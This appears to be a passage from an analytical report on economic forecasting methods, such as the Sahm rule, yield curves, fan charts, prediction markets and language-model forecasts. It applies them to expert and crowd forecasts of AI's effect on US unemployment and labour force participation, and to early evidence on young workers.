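The economist Claudia Sahm proposed the best-known warning rule in 2019, as a trigger for automatic payments to households. It signals that a recession has begun when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the previous twelve months. In today's data, the rule gives this signal in the early months of every US recession since 1970. For the recession that began in December 2007, it does so in February 2008, about nine months before the NBER announced the recession.

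The rule relies on the fact that small rises in unemployment have usually turned into large ones. It can't predict how large a rise will be, and it can't predict a sudden shock. In 2020 it gave no signal until the April figures, when unemployment was already close to 15 percent.

In July 2024 the Sahm rule signalled a recession that didn't happen, and output kept growing. Unemployment had been 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3 percent over three months, an average of 4.13 percent. The lowest such average in the previous year had been 3.6 percent, so the difference was 0.53 points, just over the threshold. Sahm herself doubted at the time that a recession had begun. Much of the rise came from immigrants and others joining the labour force faster than employers could hire them, rather than from the layoffs that usually start a recession. The rule uses only the unemployment rate, so it can't distinguish between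 these causes.

The rule could also miss a slow displacement of workers by AI. If unemployment rose steadily by 0.4 points a year, it would never be more than about 0.4 points above its low of the past twelve months. After five years, it would be 2 points higher and the rule would not have given a signal.

Interest rates give an earlier but less certain warning. Long-term rates are normally higher than short-term ones, and a reversal, which economists call an inverted yield curve, has often come before a recession. Potter (2019), then a New York Fed executive, noted in his speech *Models Only Get You So Far* that this signal had given only one false alarm since the Second World War, in the 1960s. He also recalled that Fed staff debated in 2006 and 2007 whether the signal still meant what it used to, and a severe recession followed. But the yield curve inverted again in late 2022, for about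 two years. In the spring of 2023, the New York Fed's yield curve model put the chance of a recession a year ahead at about 70 percent, but no recession came.

Potter pointed out that such probabilities are easy to misread. If a model gives a 25 percent chance of recession in each of twelve months, and the months are independent, the chance of a recession in at least one of them is 1 − 0.75¹², or 97 percent. Recession months cluster, so the true figure is far lower, but a forecaster still has to say whether a probability applies to one month or to a whole year.

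### Asking households about unemployment

Workers may notice trouble at their employer before it shows up in official statistics. Surveys in Europe ask people every month how they expect unemployment to change over the next year. In a 2021 VoxEU article, David Blanchflower and Alex Bryson compared the answers with later unemployment in 29 European countries between 1985 and 2021. When more people expected unemployment to rise, it was higher twelve months later, even after accounting for its level at the time of the survey. Fear of unemployment rose between 2007 and 2008 in 16 of 17 western European countries. But in August 2008 the Bank of England forecast no recession, even though one had begun in Britain that spring.

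Their statistical test is weaker evidence for forecasting than it looks. It included a separate adjustment for each year, which removed changes common to all the countries. The result therefore shows mainly that fear helps predict which countries will do worse than others in a given year. A forecaster in 2007 needed to know whether unemployment was about to rise everywhere, and could not have known the adjustment for 2008.

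The surveys also gave false alarms. Fear of unemployment in Britain began to rise in 2015, but the unemployment rate kept falling for almost five years. Blanchflower and Bryson also note that fear rose between 2018 and 2019 in 11 of the 17 western European countries, and suggest that a recession might have been coming even without the pandemic, but nobody can test that. The surveys do have an advantage over output figures, because they come out quickly and statisticians don't revise them.

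### Ranges and scenarios

The Bank of England has published fan charts since 1996. A fan chart surrounds the central forecast with shaded bands that grow wider for later dates, and the Bank meant its bands to contain 90 percent of outcomes. In October 2022, British inflation reached 11.1 percent, far above the top of the bands the Bank had drawn a year earlier.

The Bank then asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its methods. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), he found that its forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks and private forecasters had done about as badly. He criticised the Bank's outdated software and flaws in its main model. He recommended dropping the fan charts and publishing a few alternative scenarios alongside the central forecast.

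Bernanke thought that the Bank of England's fan charts had weak conceptual foundations, that the public paid little attention to them, and that the Bank could convey the same uncertainty more directly. The charts also show a range of outcomes without explaining why a forecast might go wrong. A scenario can show what would happen if, for example, workers demanded higher pay to make up for past inflation, and how the Bank would respond.

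The best argument for fan charts is that anyone can check them. If a forecaster says that 90 percent of outcomes will fall within a band, others can later count how many did. Economists learned from such checks that their colleagues are too confident when forecasting more than a year ahead. Scenarios without probabilities can't be tested this way. The failure in 2022 is a good reason to widen the bands, but a weak reason to stop using them. Basing the bands on past errors, as the Fed does, would keep a committee's overconfidence from making them too narrow.

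Scenarios can also be wrong when their condition comes true. In April 2020, the Office for Budget Responsibility published one in which a three-month lockdown cut British output by 35 percent and raised unemployment to 10 percent in the second quarter. Britain did lock down for roughly that long, but output fell by about a fifth, and unemployment stayed near 4 percent, partly because the government was paying the wages of workers whom employers kept on. A forecast of employment "if AI progress is rapid" likewise leaves the effects of that progress uncertain, so it needs its own range of estimates.

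### Tournaments and prediction markets

Forecasting tournaments score people on many questions with clear answers. A US intelligence research agency sponsored the best-known one from 2011 to 2015. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's team won it by picking the volunteers with the best records, whom he called superforecasters, and averaging their probabilities. Potter says they were humble, listened to other views and kept updating their forecasts.

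Tetlock's team also pushed the averages towards certainty, so that 70 percent became 85 percent. The reasoning is that each person holds only part of the evidence, so the average is too cautious. Whether this helps depends on how the score works. The tournament used the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better:

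| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Forecast of 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 |

Raising a forecast from 70 to 85 percent improves the average score only if such events happen more than 77.5 percent of the time. Professionals already tend to be overconfident in economic forecasts more than a year ahead, so the same adjustment could easily worsen the score there.

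Almost all the tournament's questions closed within a year, and most were about politics and international affairs. Its results show that some people are consistently better than others at short-range forecasting, but they are almost no evidence of how well anyone can forecast unemployment or productivity five or ten years ahead. Tetlock's earlier research found that experts' political forecasts were close to chance about five years ahead.

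Prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, have a better record on economic questions, but at even shorter horizons. In *Macroeconomic Derivatives* (2006), Refet Gürkaynak and Justin Wolfers studied a market in which banks and investors bet on upcoming US data releases, including the monthly jobs figure. The market's forecasts were similar to those from surveys of economists, and its probabilities were very well calibrated. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (2026), Anthony Diercks, Jared Katz and Jonathan Wright found that prices on the exchange Kalshi beat the consensus of economists for consumer price inflation and roughly matched it for unemployment. These contracts cover the next few data releases, for which most of the relevant information already exists.

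When forecasting further ahead, market participants have made the same mistakes as economists. The New York Fed regularly asks them how likely it is that the US will be in a recession in six months, and Potter reports that their answers stayed well below 50 percent in late 2007, as a recession began. In the spring of 2025, after the US announced large tariffs, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of a recession that year above 60 percent, and none followed. Two cases are too few to show whether the probabilities were badly calibrated, but they suggest that market participants also have trouble predicting turning points.

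The prices of contracts that take years to pay out can also understate an event's probability. If interest rates are 4 percent and the exchange pays no interest, a trader who is certain that an event will happen within five years should pay only 82 cents for a contract worth a dollar at the end. That price would look like an 82 percent probability. Few people trade such contracts, so their prices also carry less information.

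### Language models as forecasters

Language models can read news about layoffs and new products as well as tables of numbers, which might help them spot a change that statistical models miss. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (Osborn, Valecha and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first tests on the labour market. Three language models were given the recent history of job adverts on the website Indeed in 55 sectors and asked to forecast 2024 and 2025. The benchmark forecast was the average of the last three observations. The table shows typical errors, in points of an index of job adverts, for the benchmark and for the combination of language model and prompt that did best on average.

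| Forecast | Average of last three observations | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 23 | 35 |
| Annual | 39 | 26 |

The benchmark was much more accurate than the language models on the quarterly forecasts. The language models did better on the annual forecasts, probably because the benchmark was poor. It was an average of the last three years, so it would have included the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when there were far more job adverts than there were by 2024. A forecast that repeated the latest value might have done better, but Osborn and colleagues did not include one.

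Small changes in the instructions also had large effects. When the researchers asked for a growth rate for each period instead of a level, some models gave extremely large numbers. Telling a model to reason as a personnel manager gave better forecasts of job adverts than telling it to reason as a policy researcher.

All three models date from 2024, two of them were small even then, and developers have since released far more capable ones, so the results are weak evidence of what current models could do. Current models are still hard to test, because a language model may have seen the outcome in its training data. In a second set of data, on jobs related to AI, the models made smaller errors on the longer forecasts than on the shorter ones, the opposite of what one would expect. Osborn and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the years they asked about and the models' training data.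 The only safe test is to record a forecast and wait for the outcome, so testing a model's five-year forecasts takes at least five years, by which time the model will be obsolete.

Forecasters can learn faster by separately forecasting the steps between a new technology and its effect on jobs. In *Position*, an argument addressed to machine-learning researchers, Lee (2026) proposes forecasting what AI can do, how widely firms adopt it, how they reorganise work and what happens to employment. Researchers would score and update each forecast. The forecasts of capability and adoption would come due first, so a large error in either could warn forecasters before errors appeared in their unemployment forecasts. The warning would be imprecise because, as Lee notes, firms don't necessarily adopt a system just because it can do a task.

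### What each design protects against

| Design | Protects against | Does not protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging forecasts | Picking a bad model; errors that forecasters don't share | Errors that they all share |
| Restarting from the latest data | Repeating the same miss after a location shift | The shift itself; noisy or temporary changes |
| Modelling the type of shock | Misjudging the recovery from a shock that economists understand | A new type of shock |
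| Models of unemployment flows | Being slow to see layoffs or a hiring freeze | Layoffs more than about a quarter ahead |
| Letting volatility jump | Distorted relationships and narrow ranges after extreme months | A lasting change in the relationships |
| Dropping extreme months | Distorted relationships | Narrow ranges; a lasting change in the relationships |
| Sahm rule | Being slow to see that a recession has begun | Sudden shocks; slow rises in unemployment; false alarms when the labour force grows |
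| Yield curve | Ignoring the risk of an ordinary recession | False alarms; shocks from outside the economy |
| Household surveys | Relying on output figures that statisticians later revise | False alarms; unforeseeable events |
| Ranges from past errors | Treating a point forecast as certain | Shocks larger than any in the record |
| Scenarios | Planning for a single future | Misjudging the effects when the condition comes true |
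| Tournaments and prediction markets | Vague claims; overconfidence about the next few months | Errors about the next five or ten years, where they have almost no record |
| Language models | Possibly, missing news that is not in the statistics | Unstable answers; flattering tests on data they have already seen |

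## What do current forecasts say about AI and jobs?

Official forecasters expect AI to raise US growth a little over the next ten years and leave unemployment roughly unchanged. Economists who have studied the question in detail expect a somewhat larger effect on jobs, mostly through people leaving the labour force. Some of the people who build AI systems expect unemployment of 10 percent or more by 2030. All of these forecasts date from 2024 or later, and few have reached their target dates.

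### A survey of economists and AI specialists

The most detailed evidence on what experts expect comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). From October 2025 to February 2026, the survey collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 at AI companies and 25 in policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It took eight hours on average, and the economists and AI specialists earned $100 an hour.

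Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the institute's own survey, calls the economists who took part "leading". Most of them study AI, growth or technology, but only two came from the group reserved for well-known economists such as Nobel prize winners. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and about 3 percent finished. The economists who took part were younger, less often cited and more likely to be European than those who didn't. The researchers corrected for experience and region, but they could not correct for other traits that make a person willing to spend a day forecasting.

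Respondents read descriptions of three possible levels of AI capability at the end of 2030, then estimated the chance that a panel of experts would pick each level as the best match to reality.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI can do half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | AI can do almost all the freelance jobs that take five days | AI outperforms every freelance software engineer |
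| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or days |
| Robots | Can unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people; robotaxis drive anywhere people can | Can help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI specialists' | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
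| Superforecasters' | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| The public's | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not employers use it. A task counts only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. By late 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so at least the coding part of the slow scenario has more or less come true, four years early.

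Experts' views of AI may already be shifting. In February 2026 the researchers gave a shorter version of the survey to a separate group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel's median economist put the chance of the rapid scenario at 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the two groups rather than a change in views. The two groups' economic forecasts barely differed. The panel's economists expected a participation rate of 61.4 percent in 2030, and the main survey's expected 61.0 percent.

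#### What the economists forecast

The table gives the median economist's forecasts, first taking all possibilities into account and then assuming rapid AI progress. Growth figures are averages over the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| | Year | All things considered | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 2030 | 2.5% (1.0 to 4.0) | 3.3% (1.2 to 5.5) |
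| | 2050 | 2.5% (0.4 to 5.0) | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| Participation rate | 2030 | 61.0% (57.3 to 65.0) | 59.3% (54.7 to 62.3) |
| | 2050 | 58.3% (50.0 to 65.0) | 55.0% (45.5 to 61.0) |
| Unemployment rate | 2030 | 5.0% (3.0 to 7.8) | 6.0% (3.5 to 9.9) |
| | 2050 | 5.0% (2.8 to 9.8) | 6.0% (3.2 to 10.7) |

Each end of a range is the median of the figures individual economists gave, so the ranges reflect a typical economist's uncertainty but not disagreement among economists. When Karger and colleagues pooled all the economists' probabilities, the range for participation in 2050 under rapid progress widened to between 44.8 and 64.7 percent. The pooled forecast gave about a one-in-seven chance of participation below 45 percent.

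These economists expect most displaced workers to stop looking for work. In January 2025 the participation rate was 62.6 percent and unemployment was 4 percent, so about 60 percent of adults had jobs. If participation fell to 55 percent and unemployment rose to 6 percent, about 52 percent would. The share of adults with jobs would have fallen by about a seventh, but the unemployment rate would have risen by only 2 points.

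Karger and colleagues describe changes of this size as large but with historical parallels. The parallel is loose for labor force participation, which has not fallen below 58 percent since the official monthly series began in 1948.

They attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in the rapid scenario, based on a comparison with the slow one. Labor force participation, which was 62 percent in February 2026, falls 7.0 points by 2050 if progress is rapid and 2.8 points if it is slow. The difference of 4.2 points, applied to 270 million adults, is about 11 million people, which they rounded down. "Lost jobs" may be the wrong name for some of these, since several respondents thought AI might make people rich enough to choose not to work.

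Much of the expected fall in participation has little to do with AI. CBO expects a rate of about 62.1 percent in the late 2040s. The median economist surveyed expects 58.3 percent overall and 59.2 percent if AI progress is slow, so about three-quarters of the gap with CBO would remain even with slow progress. The survey responses don't fully explain this remaining gap. Some respondents mentioned ageing and lower immigration, but CBO's forecasters allow for those too.

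Pay depends on labour's share of income as well as on productivity. Under rapid AI progress, the median economist expects labour productivity to grow 3.2 percent a year to 2030, while labour's share of output falls from 55.5 to 52 percent, or about 1.3 percent a year. Together these imply that real hourly pay would grow about 1.9 percent a year, compared with about 1.6 percent under the economists' all-things-considered forecasts. On these figures, pay would grow slightly faster under rapid progress for people who keep their jobs. The AI specialists expect labour's share to fall further by 2050 under rapid progress, to 40 percent compared with the economists' 45 percent.

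Economists who expected great technical progress but modest economic change most often gave slow adoption as the reason. One pointed out that the median manufacturer took fifty years to switch to electricity. Others cited an ageing population, trade conflict, and shortages of power, chips and data centres. Karger and colleagues concede that respondents may also have kept their forecasts too close to past values, because the survey prominently displayed historical data beside each question.

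#### Do they disagree about AI or about the economy?

Two economists may forecast different participation rates because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what employers and workers will do with it. Economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that most disagreement about AI's economic effects comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the economists' pooled forecasts into four parts.

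| Source of variance | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 | Unemployment, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome, for a given level of AI progress | 85.2% | 56.7% | 81.0% |
| Disagreement about the outcome, for a given level of AI progress | 11.6% | 39.7% | 15.3% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about AI progress | 3.0% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

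Disagreement about AI progress accounts for almost none of the variance in the economists' forecasts of participation. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability below about 7 percent, and a quarter gave it 20 percent or more. The median forecast of participation in 2030 is about 2 points lower under rapid progress than under slow progress. A 13-point difference in the probability of rapid progress therefore moves a forecast by only about 0.3 points, while the typical economist's own range for 2030 is almost 8 points wide.

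The finding is much weaker for 2050. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, so two economists who agree about 2030 may expect very different AI capabilities in 2050, and the calculation counts that as disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues also note that people may have read the same scenario differently, and that their sample may not include those who expect the fastest progress. Cunningham could still be right about the gap between a typical economist and the head of an AI company.

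### What official forecasters assume

The Survey of Professional Forecasters' ten-year forecast for productivity growth rose from 1.3 to 1.8 percent a year, which would leave output per hour about 5 percent higher after a decade than under the earlier forecast. The survey has no question about how much of the change is due to AI.

CBO's forecast includes an allowance for AI, but one too small to produce a boom. CBO expects total factor productivity to grow about 0.8 percent a year from 2025 to 2029, while the economists in Karger and colleagues' study, which compares the two forecasts, expect 1.2 percent. The recent rate has been about 1 percent. For the late 2040s, CBO forecasts 1.1 percent and the economists forecast 1.5 percent.

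CBO forecasts an unemployment rate of 4.6 percent in 2026, with a likely range of 3.9 to 5.4 percent, and then a return to normal. The forecast does not include a lasting rise in unemployment caused by AI.

BLS projects that total employment will grow about 3 percent from 2024 to 2034. Its economists lower the projections for some occupations whose main tasks AI can do. For example, they expect the number of customer service representatives to fall about 5 percent. They make these adjustments cautiously because they reason that new technology has usually changed employment gradually. They expect the number of software developers and testers to grow about 15 percent, because they think growing demand for software will more than offset the time AI saves. These adjustments can move jobs between occupations but can't reduce the total much, because BLS assumes full employment in the target year.

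### Why the same formula gives 1 percent or 20 percent

Many estimates of AI's effect on productivity start from tasks. A job is a bundle of tasks, and AI makes some of them cheaper to do. The gain for the whole economy over a period is roughly:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × saving on those tasks × labour's share of their cost

Under Hulten's theorem, a saving lowers costs across the economy in proportion to how much the economy spends on the thing that gets cheaper. If AI affects a tenth of all tasks and cuts the labour they need by 30 percent, and if labour makes up 60 percent of their cost, the economy can produce the same output for 1.8 percent less (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6).

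The best-known estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, whose 2024 paper "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Merali (2025), in "Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity", used a version of the same formula and got about 20 percent.

Both calculations use 19.9 percent as the share of tasks AI can affect and 57 percent as labour's share of the cost. They use different figures for the other two inputs.

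The larger difference is the saving. Acemoglu used 27 percent, an average from early studies of call centre workers and of people doing writing tasks. Merali ran a new experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, averaging about 26 minutes each. Some worked alone and others had one of thirteen language models. Those with a model earned 81 percent more per minute, before bonuses for quality. Newer models helped more, and each year of progress cut the time a task took by about 8 percent. Merali assumed that this would continue and used the midpoint of the decade, when tasks would take 0.92⁵, or 66 percent, of the time they take now:

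1.813 / 0.66 − 1 ≈ 1.75, or a gain of 175 percent

Acemoglu also multiplied by a fourth input, the share of affected tasks that firms would find profitable to automate within ten years, which he put at about 23 percent. Merali left this input out, arguing that running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages.

| | Acemoglu | Merali | Merali, with the gain restated as a saving |
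|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 19.9% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Share of those that firms automate within ten years | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Saving on each task | 27% | 175% | 64% |
| Labour's share of cost | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 19.9% | 7.2% |

The last column corrects the units by converting productivity gains into time savings. A worker who becomes 175 percent more productive needs 1/2.75, or 36 percent, of the original time, so the saving is 64 percent. The two measures are nearly equal for small changes, but here the conversion cuts the result by almost two-thirds. Merali's 20 percent is possible only if the economy shifts very strongly towards the tasks that have become cheaper. If those tasks kept their old share of total spending, the gain would be about 12 percent.

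Putting Acemoglu's 23 percent back into the last column gives 1.7 percent. Whether the forecast is about 2 or 7 percent therefore depends on how many firms adopt AI, which experiments on individual workers can't measure. The 23 percent may be too low for software that costs a few cents per task, but firms also bear the costs of checking the output, reorganising the work and accepting responsibility for mistakes.

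In Merali's experiment, the gains from AI were much smaller on tasks that involved several steps and outside tools. But participants used plain chatbots with limited access to tools, and current systems are much better at such work. When the best models worked alone, their output earned grades of up to 6 out of 7. People using those models averaged about 4.3, no better than people using weak ones, apparently because they made good drafts worse. If that is common, firms could gain more by replacing workers with AI than by giving it to them, which would be good for productivity but bad for employment.

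Both calculations also use 19.9 percent as the share of tasks affected, a figure from a 2023 assessment of early language models. If newer systems can affect twice as many tasks, every result in the table doubles. Most other estimates fall between Acemoglu's and Merali's. Of those that Karger and colleagues review, one is a gain in total factor productivity of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year, and another is 0.5 to 1.3 points. Over ten years, those ranges come to roughly 3 to 6 percent and 5 to 14 percent.

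None of these figures is a forecast of employment, which also depends on how much more people buy. If productivity rose 20 percent and people bought only 10 percent more, employers would need about 8 percent fewer hours of work.

### Forecasts of large job losses

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. He reasoned that models were quickly becoming good at junior office work, and that employers would soon switch from using AI to help workers to using it to replace them. A month later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear while the world became much richer, but he gave no unemployment figure.

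Both men know more than most economists about what unreleased systems can do, but they have no special knowledge of how fast other companies will reorganise, which the economists in the survey thought would slow AI's effects. Amodei's range is also extreme among AI specialists. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the typical AI specialist saw a 10 percent chance that unemployment would exceed 8.3 percent in 2030. If AI progressed rapidly, that threshold rose to 10.8 percent.

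The most pessimistic group in either survey was the 51 computer scientists in the February 2026 panel. Their median forecast was that, if AI progress was rapid, the participation rate would fall to 57.4 percent by 2030 and 50 percent by 2050. A typical member saw a 10 percent chance that the rate would be below 41 percent in 2050.

#### The crowd on Metaculus

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects forecasts from anyone who signs up to the Metaculus website and from five professional forecasters whom Metaculus chose for their track records. Metaculus takes the median, giving recent forecasts more weight. In 2026, the median forecast was that total US employment would be 1 percent above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5 percent below it in 2030 and 4 percent below it in 2035.

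A 4 percent fall in employment would be a large departure from the BLS projection of a rise of about 3 percent over a similar period. If the labour force grew 3 percent and employment fell 4 percent, unemployment in 2035 would be almost 11 percent. If the people without jobs stopped looking for work instead, unemployment would stay near 4 percent and the participation rate would fall to about 58 percent. The forecasters expect a mix of higher unemployment and lower participation. Their median forecast is that unemployment among new graduates will nearly double between 2025 and 2035. They also expect the average working week to shorten by about two hours and median pay to rise.

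One of the professionals expects many jobs to survive until 2030 because part of each still needs a person, and because cheaper services attract more customers. The same forecaster expects AI to be good enough by 2035 to outweigh both effects. Another thinks new companies built around AI will need several years to displace the old ones, and compares this to photographic processing, where employment took five years to halve, between 2010 and 2015, even though digital cameras had made most of the work obsolete.

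The Metaculus forecasts differ most from BLS's on individual occupations. The forecasters expect large job cuts among software developers, an occupation BLS expects to grow, and among lawyers, financial specialists and sales representatives. They expect only a mild decline among teachers, even though researchers rate teaching as highly exposed to AI, because they think parents and schools will want a person in the classroom.

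Metaculus attributes most of the expected fall in employment to AI, partly by treating BLS's projection as a forecast for a world with little or no AI. That isn't quite right, since BLS already adjusts its projections for AI in some occupations, but the adjustments are small. Metaculus also asked for forecasts assuming AI stops improving, which would be a better test of AI's effect. Metaculus notes that its record of well-calibrated forecasts comes mostly from questions with much shorter horizons.

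### What has happened so far

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, 0.6 points below CBO's forecast for the year and near the bottom of its range. HRD America reported that December that hiring had stalled and payrolls had shrunk by 6,000 jobs ("November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs").

The unemployment rate is also far from 10 percent, but Amodei's five years run until the spring of 2030. To reach 10 percent by then, the rate would have to rise 6 points in about three and a half years. It rose faster than that after December 2007, gaining 5 points in less than two years. So far in Amodei's period, the national rate shows no sign of such a rise.

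Labour force participation may be a better indicator, since the economists expect it to fall. It fell from 62.6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026, about a third of the drop that the median economist expected by 2030. Ageing and lower immigration could explain the decline, and a single month's figure is noisy.

More direct studies of AI's effect compare exposed occupations, which have many tasks that AI could do or help with, to other occupations. Their results are mixed and mostly concern young workers.

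- **United States:** Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, of Stanford, reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. Their 2025 study had put the relative decline at 13 percent. The new paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". A February 2026 analysis by Scott Davis of the Dallas Fed found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen.
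- **Denmark:** Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in a paper revised in March 2026, found a similar decline among young workers. It was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI.
- **France:** The Banque de France reported in October 2026, in "Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people", that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. It found no discernible fall in the total number of workers.
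- **Canada:** Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics.

The Danish and Canadian results suggest that something other than AI, such as a general slowdown in hiring, explains part of the decline, but they don't rule AI out. An employer that expects to adopt AI next year may stop recruiting juniors this year, so comparing adopters with non-adopters would understate AI's effect.

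A fall in hiring with no rise in layoffs fits the economists' view that change will be gradual, since occupations have often shrunk through fewer people entering them. It also fits an early stage of what Amodei described, which starts with entry-level jobs. We can't yet tell from the national unemployment rate which is happening. If young people in the most exposed occupations would normally make up 2 percent of all workers, and 19 percent of them were instead out of work and still looking, the rate would be about 0.4 percentage points higher, which is less than CBO's forecast error for 2026.

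## How much should the record change forecasts of AI's effect on jobs?

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the typical economist expects US unemployment of 5.0 percent in 2030 and sees an 80 percent chance that it will be between 3.0 and 7.8 percent. Forecasters' past errors are a good reason to check whether that range is wide enough. They also bear on whether it is centred correctly, and on how much a calm forecast should reassure us when many economists share it.

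### How much wider should the ranges be?

Judging by the errors reported by Liberty Street Economics, forecasters' ranges for output growth and inflation one to two years ahead should have been 1.4 to 2 times as wide. The table widens the economists' forecast ranges for 2030 by multiplying the distance from the median to each end by those factors.

| Forecast for 2030 | Median | Published 80% range | Stretched 1.4 times | Stretched 2 times |
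|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth (five-year average) | 2.5% | 1.0 to 4.0% | 0.4 to 4.6% | −0.5 to 5.5% |
| Unemployment rate | 5.0% | 3.0 to 7.8% | 2.2 to 8.9% | 1.0 to 10.6% |
| Participation rate | 61.0% | 57.3 to 65.0% | 55.8 to 66.6% | 53.6 to 69.0% |

The published ranges and the stretch factors are both measurements, but applying the factors to forecasts of AI's effect on jobs is an assumption. The factors come from forecasts over one to two years, none of which covered unemployment or participation. The bottom of the widest unemployment range is also unrealistic, since the rate has never been below 2.5 percent in the modern series.

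Widening the forecast range matters most for extreme outcomes. Suppose that outcomes above the median follow the upper half of a normal distribution with its 90th percentile at 7.8 percent. The chance of unemployment of 10 percent or more in 2030 is then about 1 percent. It rises to 5 percent if the range is 1.4 times as wide, and to 13 percent if it is twice as wide. So a forecaster could accept the economists' central estimate, correct for the largest overconfidence on record, and find a 13 percent chance that unemployment reaches at least 10 percent, the low end of Dario Amodei's prediction.

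The record for unemployment supports a smaller correction. An 80 percent range covers 2.56 standard deviations of a normal distribution, so the economists' 4.8-point range implies a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. The typical three-year error in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* was 2.0 points. The typical economist therefore already allows for errors about as large as those in the past record, which includes the financial crisis. The participation range is also wide. Its lower end is 3.7 points below the median, which is more than the 3.2 points by which participation fell when the economy closed in the spring of 2020.

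Forecasters probably still underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. US unemployment has been 10 percent or higher in 15 of the roughly 950 months since 1948, and AI caused none of those. An economist who thinks AI adds to the risk should put the chance of unemployment that high in a given month above the historical rate of 1.6 percent.

Disagreement among economists is another reason for a wider range. Karger and colleagues also pooled all the economists' distributions, which gave a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points for unemployment in 2030. That is about 1.35 times the typical economist's standard deviation, so anyone who uses the pooled forecast has already made most of the smaller correction.

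A stretch factor can also be read as a claim about AI. Suppose ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, and AI adds a separate, unrelated error with a standard deviation of *a*. The total is then:

√(2² + *a*²)

If *a* is about 2 points, the total is 1.4 times the ordinary error. AI would then add as much uncertainty to unemployment forecasts as recessions, oil prices and everything else have in the past. If *a* is about 3.5 points, the total is twice the ordinary error. If *a* is 1 point, the range should be only 12 percent wider.

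### Is the uncertainty about AI or about the economy?

The survey's scenarios offer another way to build the range. If each scenario has probability *p*, average *m* and standard deviation *s*, the overall variance is:

variance = sum over scenarios of *p* × (*s*² + (*m* − *M*)²)

*M* is the probability-weighted average of the scenarios' *m* values. The *s*² part is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which scenario would occur. The (*m* − *M*)² part is the uncertainty added by not knowing which one will occur.

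The economists supplied most of the inputs for unemployment in 2030. They gave probabilities and medians for all three scenarios, and the medians can stand in for averages. Their range for rapid progress, 3.5 to 9.9 percent, implies an *s* of 2.5. They gave no ranges for slow and moderate progress, so the 1.7 in the table is an assumption, chosen to make the total match their overall range.

*M* = (0.386 × 5.0) + (0.474 × 5.0) + (0.140 × 6.0) = 5.14

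| AI progress | *p* | *m* | *s* | *p* × *s*² | *p* × (*m* − *M*)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 5.0% | 1.7 (assumed) | 1.12 | 0.01 |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 5.0% | 1.7 (assumed) | 1.37 | 0.01 |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 6.0% | 2.5 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| **All** | 100% | 5.14% | 1.87 | 3.36 | 0.12 |

Uncertainty within the scenarios accounts for 3.36 of the total variance of 3.48, or more than 96 percent. Karger and colleagues got almost the same share when they fitted a distribution to each economist's answers.

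The reason is that the economists expect rapid progress to add only one point to unemployment. With two possible outcomes *d* points apart, the variance between them is *p*(1 − *p*)*d*². If *d* is 1, that can't exceed 0.25, even for someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not. For the two kinds of uncertainty to be equal, rapid progress would have to add about 5.3 points:

*d* = √(3.36 / (0.14 × 0.86)) ≈ 5.3

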